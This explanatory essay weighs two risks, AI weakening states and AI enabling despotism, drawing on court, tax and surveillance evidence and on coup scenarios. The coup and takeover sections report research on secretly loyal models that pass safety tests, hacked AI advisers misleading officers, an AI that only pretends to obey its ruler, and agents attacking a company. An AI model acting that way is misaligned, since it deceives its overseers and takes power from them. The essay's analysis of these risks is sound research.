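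The theory barely covers the use of force. A contractor's promise has value because a court can enforce it. Hammond accepts that competing private jurisdictions would be vulnerable to conquest. Private towns would still need outside protection or have to provide it themselves.

### The forecast for 2024 to 2027

Hammond dated his predictions, so the first part can be checked, although the period it covers has a year left. He expected the vast majority of online content to be synthetic within a few years. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI had written about half of newly published web articles. He also expected the news media and Hollywood to be the first to fight back, and they did. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025.

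He also predicted that AI agents would leak onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close, but it was a break-in at one company, not a worm that spread by itself.

His prediction of a global rush to nationalise computing has not come true so far, since private companies own most of it. Governments have, though, competed to build up AI at home. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concludes that this race is making states stronger, as wars did in Tilly's account. But Wang chose four countries where the government had expanded its efforts, and relied heavily on official statements and strategies, which are better evidence of what governments want than of what they can do.

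Hammond often predicted the direction of change correctly but overestimated its scale. But he was too cautious about the courts, expecting AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm them only in the early 2030s.

### Seeing and hiding

Legibility is the extent to which a state can see and record what people and organisations in its territory do. The term comes from James C. Scott, who described hill peoples hiding their crops from tax collectors. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect a "legibility arms race". Governments could use AI to analyse payments, camera footage and records as they come in. People who want to hide could use it to create complicated financial structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents could produce more transactions than any office can follow. The shift from cash to electronic payments has already helped both sides.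 It helped India reduce its black market, while cryptocurrency opened new ways to launder money.

Suppose a tax office can examine 10,000 returns a year. If AI makes its inspectors four times as fast, they can examine 40,000. But if AI accountants also make each return take six times as much work to examine, the inspectors get through fewer than 6,700. The government writes the rules, so it can demand records in a standard format and refuse a deduction to anyone who doesn't supply them. If that brought the work per return down from six times the original amount to twice, inspectors could examine 20,000 returns. This works on a company that wants a deduction or a valid property title, but not on a smuggler who wants to stay unknown.

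Information also helps the state only if officials act on it. In a field trial in an Indian state, Taha Barwahwala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to spot fake firms set up to evade tax. Inspectors visited the addresses and found that the model was accurate. But the visits did not significantly increase the number of cancelled registrations or the tax recovered, compared with a randomly chosen group of suspicious firms that nobody inspected. Bullock and colleagues note that the tax department had no clear process for following up the warnings.

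### Courts

The clearest measured strain is in the courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied about 4.6 million American federal civil cases, excluding those from prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 per cent, and the number of such cases reached 41,490, up from an earlier average of 23,210. Nearly all of the growth came from people bringing lawsuits, while defendants without a lawyer became slightly less common.

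That pattern is consistent with AI making complaints easier to write. Self-representation also grew most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a complaint depends largely on telling a clear story, and hardly at all in areas such as patents. An AI detector flagged one of 800 complaints from before capable chatbots existed, 1 per cent of the sampled complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

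Everyone got chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners, who can rarely use chatbots, as a rough comparison group. The share filing without a lawyer rose 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after they allowed for an earlier trend. But most prisoners already filed without a lawyer, so their share had little room to grow.

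The extra cases make more work for judges and clerks. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries (recorded steps such as motions or orders) per court in their first six months than before AI. There were more cases, and the average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Yet the share of cases that ended within six months hardly changed.

Suppose a court can decide 100 cases a month and receives 95. If filings rise by 14 per cent, roughly how far all federal civil filings have risen above their pre-AI average, the court receives 108 a month and its backlog grows by eight each month. After two years, a new case waits about two months longer. The delay keeps growing until the court speeds up or turns more cases away. Patrick Schiltz, a federal chief judge in Minnesota, has called the surge an existential threat, according to ArentFox Schiff's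 *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. The figures so far point to a growing workload but not to a breakdown.

AI does not seem to help self-represented plaintiffs win. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that complaints with signs of AI writing cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of similar complaints without those signs. People with weak cases may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI made their cases worse. Before chatbots, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

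More lawsuits can be a sign of confidence in the state. People in early modern England took more of their quarrels to court as the country became less violent. Courts would lose authority if people gave up on them, perhaps because cases took too long or because people new to the courts nearly always lost.

Applications to Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, have risen more steeply. Its president, Adam Hatcher, said it used to receive 30,000 to 31,000 a year and expected 53,000 to 54,000 in the year to June 2026, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher calls AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. The government had also widened the tribunal's powers, but according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid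 agent?*, Hatcher said the growth came from traditional claims such as unfair dismissal. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) says tight budgets and several very large cases have also made the workload harder to handle.

The tribunal and the government began to adapt within about three years. The tribunal is testing early phone calls to settle disputes and building an AI tool to check workplace agreements. *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would let the tribunal decide some cases from documents alone and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that since 20 October, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare documents has had to disclose it and check the results. These rules restore some of the effort that AI removed from filing a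 claim. It is too early to know whether they will reduce the caseload, or whether they will also deter people with good claims.

### Public comments

American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, so a large number of comments can delay regulation. In 2025 an air quality agency in southern California received 20,000 comments against a plan to encourage heat pumps, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Planning Magazine reports that only five replied, and that three of them said they had sent nothing. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency never established that AI wrote them.

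Government agencies were receiving mass comments on proposed rules before chatbots existed. ACUS's *Mass, Computer Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) describes almost 22 million comments on a single internet rule in 2017, of which about 6 per cent were unique. Agencies could group the copies and answer them together, and *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concluded that such campaigns were not a crisis. AI makes grouping harder because it can word every comment differently, a problem raised in Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*. Agencies have started to use AI too. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to sort comments by whether the writer supports a rule. This creates a legal risk because agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and nobody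 can fully explain how these models produce their outputs.

### Taxation

Hammond expects tax revenue to fall in the 2030s as income moves from wages to profits. The concern is reasonable because governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits, but economic growth could offset the loss. Suppose a country has an output of 100 and taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent.

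| | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour earns 60% of income | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Labour earns 40% | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Labour earns 40%, output grows to 120 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 25.2 |
| The same, but a fifth of capital income escapes tax | 14.4 | 8.6 | 23 |

Output has to grow by about 14 per cent to make up for the tax revenue lost when labour's share falls. Without growth, the government could restore its revenue by raising the tax on capital from 15 to 20 per cent. Both remedies depend on the government being able to tax the profits. A country that buys its AI from abroad may lose wages while the profits go to California. Its government may also need more money, since people who lose their jobs pay less tax and claim more benefits.

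Real tax systems can be even more lopsided than the example. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. They argued that this encourages companies to automate jobs even when machines are hardly more productive than the workers.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that if AI replaced most labour, governments could rely first on taxes on consumption, because people spend their income whether it comes from wages or from shares. Rich countries already get roughly 30 per cent of their revenue this way. Such taxes fall most heavily on the poor unless the government returns part of the money to them. Later, AI systems might use much of the economy's output to build more AI. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments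 would have to tax the AI systems themselves. This is theory about an economy that doesn't exist yet, but it suggests that revenue depends on whether parliaments change the tax code in time.

Hammond also predicted that AI accountants would overwhelm the American tax agency, the IRS, and that its audit rate would collapse. The rate had already fallen from about 0.9 per cent of individual returns for 2010 to 0.25 per cent for 2019, largely because Congress had cut the agency's budget. In 2025 the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in a few months. Political decisions have evidently weakened the agency much faster than AI has so far.

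### Private guards, arbitrators and schools

Private provision of public services was growing long before chatbots appeared. South Africa has roughly three private guards for every police employee. Private policing can work well for the people it covers. The University of Pennsylvania pays for its own police in part of Philadelphia, and John MacDonald and colleagues (2016) found that the extra patrols were associated with 45 to 60 per cent less crime. The state gives those officers their powers, so they do not break its monopoly on force.

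Arbitration has displaced courts more directly. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated that by 2017 more than half of American private-sector workers without a union had signed away the right to sue their employer, up from about 2 per cent in 1992. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, an early version of the AI judges Hammond imagined. A human reviews its decisions. The losing side still obeys largely because a public court will enforce the award.

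Private arbitration can be overloaded too. In 2019 about 5,000 couriers filed separate arbitration claims against the delivery company DoorDash, which had required them to use arbitration and give up joint lawsuits. The company faced more than $9 million in fees and tried to avoid arbitrating, but a federal judge ordered it to do so.

The share of American children taught at home roughly doubled after 2019, to around 6 per cent, mostly because of the pandemic. More than a million pupils now use public money for private education because state legislatures voted to fund it. None of this shows that AI is driving people away from public services. If AI did do so, the greater risk might be political, because families who buy their own security and schooling have less reason to vote for the taxes that pay for everyone else's.

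### What governments have gained from AI

In France, tax officials used AI to search aerial photographs for swimming pools that owners had not declared. By 2022 they had found more than 20,000 in nine departments, worth about €10 million in tax. Pools are an easy target because they are large and blue, and owners cannot move them abroad. Choosing whom to audit is harder, but Marco Battaglini and colleagues estimated from Italian records that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would uncover over a third more evasion. Their estimate relies on past data, and the Indian trial showed that such gains can disappear in practice.

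Simple software may do more for the poorest states, which could suffer most if their power weakens. In a randomised trial in Ghana, James Dzansi and colleagues (2022) gave some local tax collectors tablets with maps to help them find the properties on their rounds. The tablets used no advanced AI, but the collectors who had them delivered 27 per cent more bills and collected 103 per cent more money than those without.

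Governments can also use AI to find people who need help. During the pandemic, Togo used mobile phone data and machine learning to choose who would receive emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) calculated that this approach missed 4 to 21 per cent fewer eligible people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A complete register of households would have worked better, but Togo had none and could not safely create one then.

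The evidence from office work is weaker. In late 2024 about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the assistant had made staff more productive.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud, and the system treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, demanded repayments that ruined some of them, and dismissed their complaints for years. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

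## How does this risk differ from the fear of AI-backed authoritarian rule?

The Dutch cabinet fell because journalists and members of parliament could find out what officials had done and hold ministers accountable. Many writers on AI worry less about a weak state than about a government that escapes such restraint. That government would know far more about its critics and need far fewer people to carry out its orders.

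### Coups without soldiers

The most detailed account of how a small group might take power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse an order to storm parliament. Machines doing the same jobs would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

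Suppose a president needs twenty officers to join a coup, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is about 1 per cent. If one AI system commands all twenty units, the president needs only that system to obey. In practice, officers watch one another, and each is more likely to join if he expects the rest to. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Forethought suggests that a plotter could exploit this by hacking the AI adviser that most officers rely on and making it tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

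Leaders could openly acquire AI systems that obey them. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that weapons follow his orders, and a war scare would leave little time to debate exceptions to obedience. A developer could also make a system secretly loyal to a particular person or group, so that it passed its safety tests and served them later. The chief executive of an AI company might order its systems to build this loyalty into their successors, and have each generation pass it on, until some of them controlled an army's drones.

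Other routes depend on a few people keeping the best capabilities for themselves. Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could seize an army's robots, especially if the robots shared software flaws. A company with automated factories could switch from making ordinary robots to making armed drones before the government noticed. A president without robots could use a huge AI workforce to find legal loopholes, win elections and prosecute opponents selectively. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in mature democracies, and it thinks AI could make those democracies vulnerable too.

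Most of the military routes need machines that can replace soldiers entirely, which no army has yet. Forethought also acknowledged in 2025 that building a hidden loyalty into a well-known model undetected would be very hard. The evidence on exclusive access is mixed. Open models have stayed only a few months behind the leading ones, but companies already reserve some hacking abilities for approved customers.

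Forethought puts some trust in contracts, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department tested this idea. Stead and Hobbs call it a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Anthropic kept its terms, but the department turned to OpenAI. One supplier's refusal therefore protects the public only if the other suppliers would also refuse.

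### Losing the power to refuse

Citizens could lose the protection of being needed by their government even if nobody plots a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, recruits, clerks and judges. The paper suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, although people rarely notice it because no state has ever been without it.

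Soldiers and police officers can overthrow a ruler, stand aside while others do it, or refuse an order. They also come from the population they police, so a ruler who mistreats that population may lose their support. Ben Ali and Mubarak fell in 2011 once their generals stopped protecting them. If their armies had consisted of machines that answered to the president, the generals could not have made that choice. Better surveillance could also let a government break up a protest before it grew large.

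The same reasoning applies to taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 80 comes from workers. If half of them strike for a year, it loses 40. If AI companies later pay 90 of the 100 and workers pay 10, the same strike costs the government 5, and it can wait until the strikers run out of money. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolt. A government that feared neither revolt nor strikes could take the vote away with little risk.

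Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Unlike oil, though, AI would also replace soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues therefore make a good case that AI would remove one reason for governments to serve their people, but they do not show that law, habit and party competition would be too weak to keep governments doing so.

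They expect governments to automate anyway, because rival states will be doing it, machines may cost less than staff, and machines that work as intended do not take bribes or build a following of their own. Each step could make a government better at its job, so citizens might have little reason to object until they had lost most of their influence.

### Control by a handful of people

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats coups as one part of a larger danger. Its guide to the problem, Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, describes a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. Seizures of power could lead to this future, as could enormous wealth or anything that stopped the public from understanding what was happening and organising against it. In Hadshar's invented scenario, two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask their AI advisers whether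 they should. Most of the advisers come from those two companies and argue persuasively for the merger.

Wealth could grow fast enough to matter by itself. Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Suppose one reached 1 per cent and then doubled every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent. It would match the rest of the world combined after about seven years and account for 99 per cent of world output after about fourteen. The calculation assumes that no rival catches up, that no government taxes or seizes the company, and that it never runs short of land, power or customers.

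Hadshar accepts that such outcomes are speculative. The supply of AI hardware is at least concentrated enough to make a monopoly imaginable. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. But Nvidia sells to many competing AI companies, so the industry is still far from having a single owner.

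These accounts agree closely, partly because they have contributors in common. Hadshar also co-wrote the Forethought report, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the accounts were independent.

### Evidence from China

The best evidence that AI already helps an autocracy comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of unrest in Chinese cities with records of government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the study covers 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition, and places that bought more of it had less unrest later.

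The purchases also helped the companies that sold the technology. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and raises the country's capacity for innovation. This undermines the hope that autocracies will fall behind in AI because they stifle new ideas, at least in facial recognition, where purchases made to control people funded some of the research.

The list of incidents came from a database built on news reports, which is a weakness in a country that censors the news. If officials became better at hiding protests while they were buying cameras, the cameras would look more effective than they were. A city may also hire more police after a riot, which makes the cameras' effect hard to isolate. And a fall in protests is weak evidence of whether people have become content or frightened.

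The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) studied an earlier police information system that spread across Chinese counties. Local governments with the system arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. A ruler who knows who his opponents are has less need to win everyone's goodwill through redistribution.

Surveillance in China has made protest more dangerous but not impossible. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police later traced protesters through phone data and facial recognition. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though it may already have been planning to do so.

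### How the two risks compare

| | A weakened state | AI-backed authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Armed groups, criminals and some companies | A ruler, a faction or the heads of a few AI companies |
| Who loses | People who rely on public police, courts and benefits, above all in poor states | Almost everyone outside the ruling group, including former officials and soldiers |
| Mechanism | Private groups gain capability faster than governments adapt | AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers need |
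| Early signs | Police avoid some districts, court backlogs grow, tax evasion rises | Weapons or agencies answer to one person, few people can use the best models, courts and newspapers lose their independence |
| Kind of harm | Killing, extortion, loss of public services | Repression, loss of political rights, possibly mass killing by the state |
| Reversibility | Often possible while some institutions survive, but nobody can undo mass deaths | Probably harder, if strikes and revolts stop working |
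| Remedies | Stronger defences, faster courts and tax offices, limits on the most dangerous models | Independent oversight, several AI suppliers, limits on surveillance and on autonomous weapons at home |

Some early signs could point to either risk. A city that buys facial recognition after a riot might be a weak government trying to catch up or a strong one tightening its control. It helps to know whether a judge or a newspaper can find out what the police do with the pictures.

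The largest difference may be how long each condition lasts. An autocracy with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year survives for twenty years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, the average would be two hundred years. Hadshar gives several reasons to expect AI to lower that chance. People whose labour nobody needs can't strike effectively, AI systems could pursue a dictator's aims after his death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. Stead and Hobbs add that a ruler with loyal AI would no longer depend on the generals and senior officials who usually remove leaders.

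No AI-run autocracy has existed, so nobody can measure how likely one is to fall. The AI systems might fail, rivals might hack them, and the ruler's heirs might fight over who controls them. Recovery from disorder isn't guaranteed either, as Somalia's long period without a central government shows.

### The narrow corridor with AI in it

Bullock and colleagues describe both dangers using Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor between despotism and a state too weak to govern. They consider AI systems that match or exceed the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. A country could slip into despotism if its government used such systems for surveillance and enforcement, or end up with too weak a state if private groups adopted them much faster than the government did.

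Technology has changed countries' positions in the corridor before. Bullock and colleagues cite van Noort's argument that factory work helped bring about democracy by making mass protest more likely and more damaging to suppress. Governments responded with social security and formal bargaining with unions. AI could reverse the effect van Noort describes, because automated factories would have no workers to go on strike.

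A state can also become more despotic without passing new laws. Many laws are bearable because officials enforce them loosely. American drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police usually let them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the US road safety agency had the company recall it in 2022. Cameras with AI could hold every driver to that standard and enforce the law just as strictly for every other minor offence. Bullock and colleagues see one benefit in strict enforcement, since it would expose bad laws and might push legislators to change them.

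The corridor has only two sides, the state and society, which makes AI companies hard to place. An AI company is outside the state, but it can grow stronger while ordinary people grow weaker. It is clearer to ask separately whether the state and the public gain or lose control, meaning the ability to get what they want even when others resist.

| | The public gains control | The public loses control |
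|---|---|---|
| **The state gains control** | A capable state that people can still restrain | Despotic Leviathan |
| **The state loses control** | Communities govern themselves | Companies, armed groups or AI systems decide |

The state and its citizens can both gain control, because there is no fixed amount to divide between them. Bullock and colleagues give an example from American taxation. An automated system selects many low-income workers for audit because their returns are simple enough for old software to check. Better AI could read the complicated returns of rich people, so the government would collect more of what they owe, and poorer taxpayers would face fewer audits over trivial errors. If poorer taxpayers also had good AI advice, they could challenge the mistakes that remained.

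When the state loses control, the public gains it only if people can govern themselves, as Somali clans partly did. If a gang takes over a district, both the state and the residents lose control. So part of what Bullock and colleagues call the absent Leviathan, such as insurgents coordinating through AI, belongs in the bottom right of the table.

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about AI systems ending up in that same position. Ministers might still formally make every decision, but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Judges and voters might need AI to understand the resulting laws. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence. In the worst version, they can't secure food or land because institutions that no longer need them use both for other purposes.

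This outcome assumes that the people who own and use AI lose control of it, though they have strong reasons to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who slowed down to check what the AI was doing would lose out to competitors. If the owners did keep control, the result could instead be rule by a company or a despotic state. Forethought points out that a coup leader could also fail to control his AI. If it only pretended to obey him, he might take power with its help and then lose that power to it.

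### Does disorder produce despotism?

In an essay in The New Atlantis, Sims predicts both dangers at once, in different places. Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia would adapt to cheap autonomous weapons. Their governments would scan communications and reading habits for signs of discontent and keep a file on everyone inside their borders. Elsewhere, states would survive in name only. Companies might govern some of these areas, as the Hudson's Bay Company did in much of what is now Canada, and warlords with drones might govern others.

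In this forecast, disorder is the justification for the police state. Sims takes that justification seriously. He notes that parts of Germany lost half their people in the Thirty Years War, and he tells defenders of liberal democracy not to fear a stronger state instinctively. But he also expects governments to use the threat as an excuse, and he doubts that people under such surveillance would clearly be better off than those in the lawless regions.

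Disorder recently helped President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador gather power, and he relied on soldiers and prisons and hardly needed AI. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature suspended several constitutional rights, and the police then arrested more than 80,000 people, some of them innocent. By 2024 the official homicide rate was about 2 per 100,000, down from more than 100 in 2015. Bukele won re-election that year with about 85 per cent of the vote, although the constitution had long seemed to forbid a second consecutive term, and in 2025 his party abolished presidential term limits.

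But Bukele's party had already replaced the country's top judges in 2021, before the worst of the killing, and homicide had been falling for years. Disorder made his measures popular, but they were hard to challenge because the country had lost its independent judges. Britain kept holding elections through decades of bombing and shooting in Northern Ireland. It began interning suspects without trial in 1971 but ended the practice in 1975. Colombia held competitive elections through most of a much longer insurgency.

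Disorder therefore makes despotism more likely, and Forethought likewise lists turmoil among the causes of coups, but the outcome depends on which institutions still work and on the type of defence. People in Ukraine's Kharkiv region have put up nets against drones, a defence that doesn't require monitoring what anyone reads. If governments can protect power stations and hospitals with physical barriers and better software, Sims's police state becomes less necessary.

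Authoritarian rule can also lead to disorder. Barre's rule in Somalia ended in state collapse, and Assad's violence against protesters helped start a civil war in Syria. A ruler who uses AI to silence complaints may stop hearing about the problems that will eventually bring him down. AI could delay collapse for a long time without removing its causes.

### Do the remedies conflict?

Keeping a dangerous model secret protects people from criminals but gives whoever holds it an advantage over everyone else. Releasing the model would remove that advantage, but criminals could then use it too. Forethought argues that governments might merge all advanced AI development into one secure project to keep it away from terrorists and rival states, and that this project would be an ideal place to launch a coup from.

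Several institutions could have access to a dangerous model, rather than only one or everybody. Suppose that each institution with access has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power and a 1 per cent chance of letting the model leak. Suppose also that a seizure succeeds only if every holder takes part, because any holder that did not could resist it.

| Number of holders | Chance of a successful seizure | Chance of a leak |
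|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 5% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 63% |

Adding a second holder of a dangerous capability removes most of the coup risk and adds little risk of a leak, but adding the hundredth does almost nothing more to prevent a coup. Extra holders help only if they are independent, since five agencies that all answer to one president may behave like a single holder. Forethought therefore suggests sharing dangerous capabilities with outside auditors, government testing institutes and members of the legislature as well as the executive.

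The political scientist Ian Bremmer prefers much wider release. He argues in Nepali Times that only the success of decentralised, open-source AI can prevent a future of centralised control. His example is Taiwanese engineers and activists who are building a public model on top of one from DeepSeek, a company in authoritarian China. He admits that open models could also help malicious people. They also would not remove the advantage of whoever owns the most computing power.

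Some measures reduce both dangers. Strong security at an AI company makes it harder for a gang to steal a model and, if it also applies to senior executives, harder for them to secretly make the model loyal to them. Giving new hacking tools first to the people who defend hospitals, power grids and military systems helps protect those systems from both criminals and anyone planning a coup by hacking. Several parties would have to monitor this work, because someone looking for flaws to repair could keep some secret for his own use.

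Other remedies reduce one danger but create another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. In a similar example from Hadshar, closer government oversight makes it harder for an AI company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Bostrom's preventive policing is the extreme case, because it would give someone the means to watch everybody in order to stop small groups from killing millions.

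### Who ranks which risk higher

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, though below the danger of AI systems taking power. Hadshar's reasons are that the harm could be vast and permanent, that only a few dozen people work on the problem, and that some remedies look practical. The ranking reflects where extra effort would do the most good, so it does not imply that despotism is more likely than disorder. She also lists the counterargument that if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, would be much lower. She thinks it is unclear whether concentration would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall.

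Forethought more firmly opposes giving any single actor sole access to a dangerous capability. Wittes and Blum, writing a decade earlier about attacks by anyone on anyone, were more willing to expand governments' surveillance powers. In his essays for FAI, Hammond mostly expects governments to lose power to private organisations. His later paper with Bullock and Krier gives roughly equal weight to the dangers of a weakened state and an authoritarian one.

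Much of this disagreement comes from different forecasts about AI. Hadshar says power might stay dispersed if many companies compete, cheap models remain good and no developer gets a runaway lead. Small groups would gain the most under those same conditions, so evidence against extreme concentration is often evidence for more diffusion. Which risk is greater also depends on the country. Cheap drones are the bigger danger for a government that has few skilled officials and faces an armed rebellion. People whose state already watches them closely have more to fear from better cameras.

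Bremmer ranks centralisation first because closed models are currently ahead and because control over data has already helped governments and large companies more than citizens. He once argued that very open and very closed countries were both stable, and that those in between were likely to break down. He now expects AI to make both kinds more fragile for a time. Later, as a few actors gain control of the most advanced models, he expects autocracies to grow stronger and democracies to weaken. In that sequence, a democracy would face disorder first, and the emergency powers it adopted in response would still be available when a few actors controlled the best models.

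## What could keep states effective without making them despotic?

A government that has already prepared for cheap hacking tools and homemade drones has less reason to declare an emergency when they arrive. Six kinds of preparation have serious advocates, ranging from keeping the most dangerous AI out of private hands to letting people leave the state altogether. They challenge different premises of the argument that AI will break down order.

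### Restricting the most dangerous capabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for restriction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and small rogue states, much as governments have done with enriched uranium. The plan attacks the premise that AI makes powerful capabilities cheap, since a low price doesn't help buyers if no one will sell to them.

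Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, weights and users. Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer and any later transfer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate which country it was in by timing signals from known landmarks, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong one. Companies would guard their models' weights against terrorists and rogue employees, though Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping out a superpower's spies is unrealistic. Governments would agree to ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist. Ordinary users would get a model that refuses dangerous requests, while a virologist who proved her identity and her need could get one that answers them.

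Anthropic already applies checks of this kind to buyers of its least restricted hacking model. Large companies will probably pass such checks more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software, even if thousands of businesses depend on that software.

A restriction of this kind works until somebody publishes an open model with the same abilities, which in hacking has recently taken four to seven months. Controls on chips might lengthen the delay, but they get harder to apply every year. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 156 in four years and two or three in eight. Inspections would then have to extend from a few dozen data centres to offices and homes.

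Smuggling also weakens control over chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Copied model weights are even harder to contain than chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation will not solve the problem permanently. They want it to allow time for measures such as tougher infrastructure and stockpiles of protective equipment. It would also give governments a register of who owns powerful chips, and perhaps a way to switch those chips off. A ruler could use both against opponents at home. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to let a rival dominate them. That threat might restrain a government with ambitions abroad, but it offers little protection to people whose government wants to dominate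 only its own citizens.

### Using the delay to build defences

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the delay an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when a few expensive models first gain an ability and ends when almost anyone can get it. She would rather society used this time to adapt than tried to extend it forever, because permanent control would need increasingly intrusive monitoring. She is disputing the premise that states can't adapt in time.

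How much a buffer helps depends on how fast defenders work. The table is based on the assumption that an organisation fixes half of its remaining weaknesses in each period.

| Time needed to fix half | Weaknesses left after a 6-month buffer | Left after a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | Almost none |
| 3 months | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% |

Doubling the speed of repairs would help a hospital in the bottom row as much as doubling the buffer, since either would leave it with half of its weaknesses. A longer buffer requires every developer of open models to wait, including those in China, whereas a government can supply the money and staff for faster repairs by itself. But faster repairs are not always possible. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some power and water systems can't stop for an update, and that some run on software whose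 maker has gone out of business.

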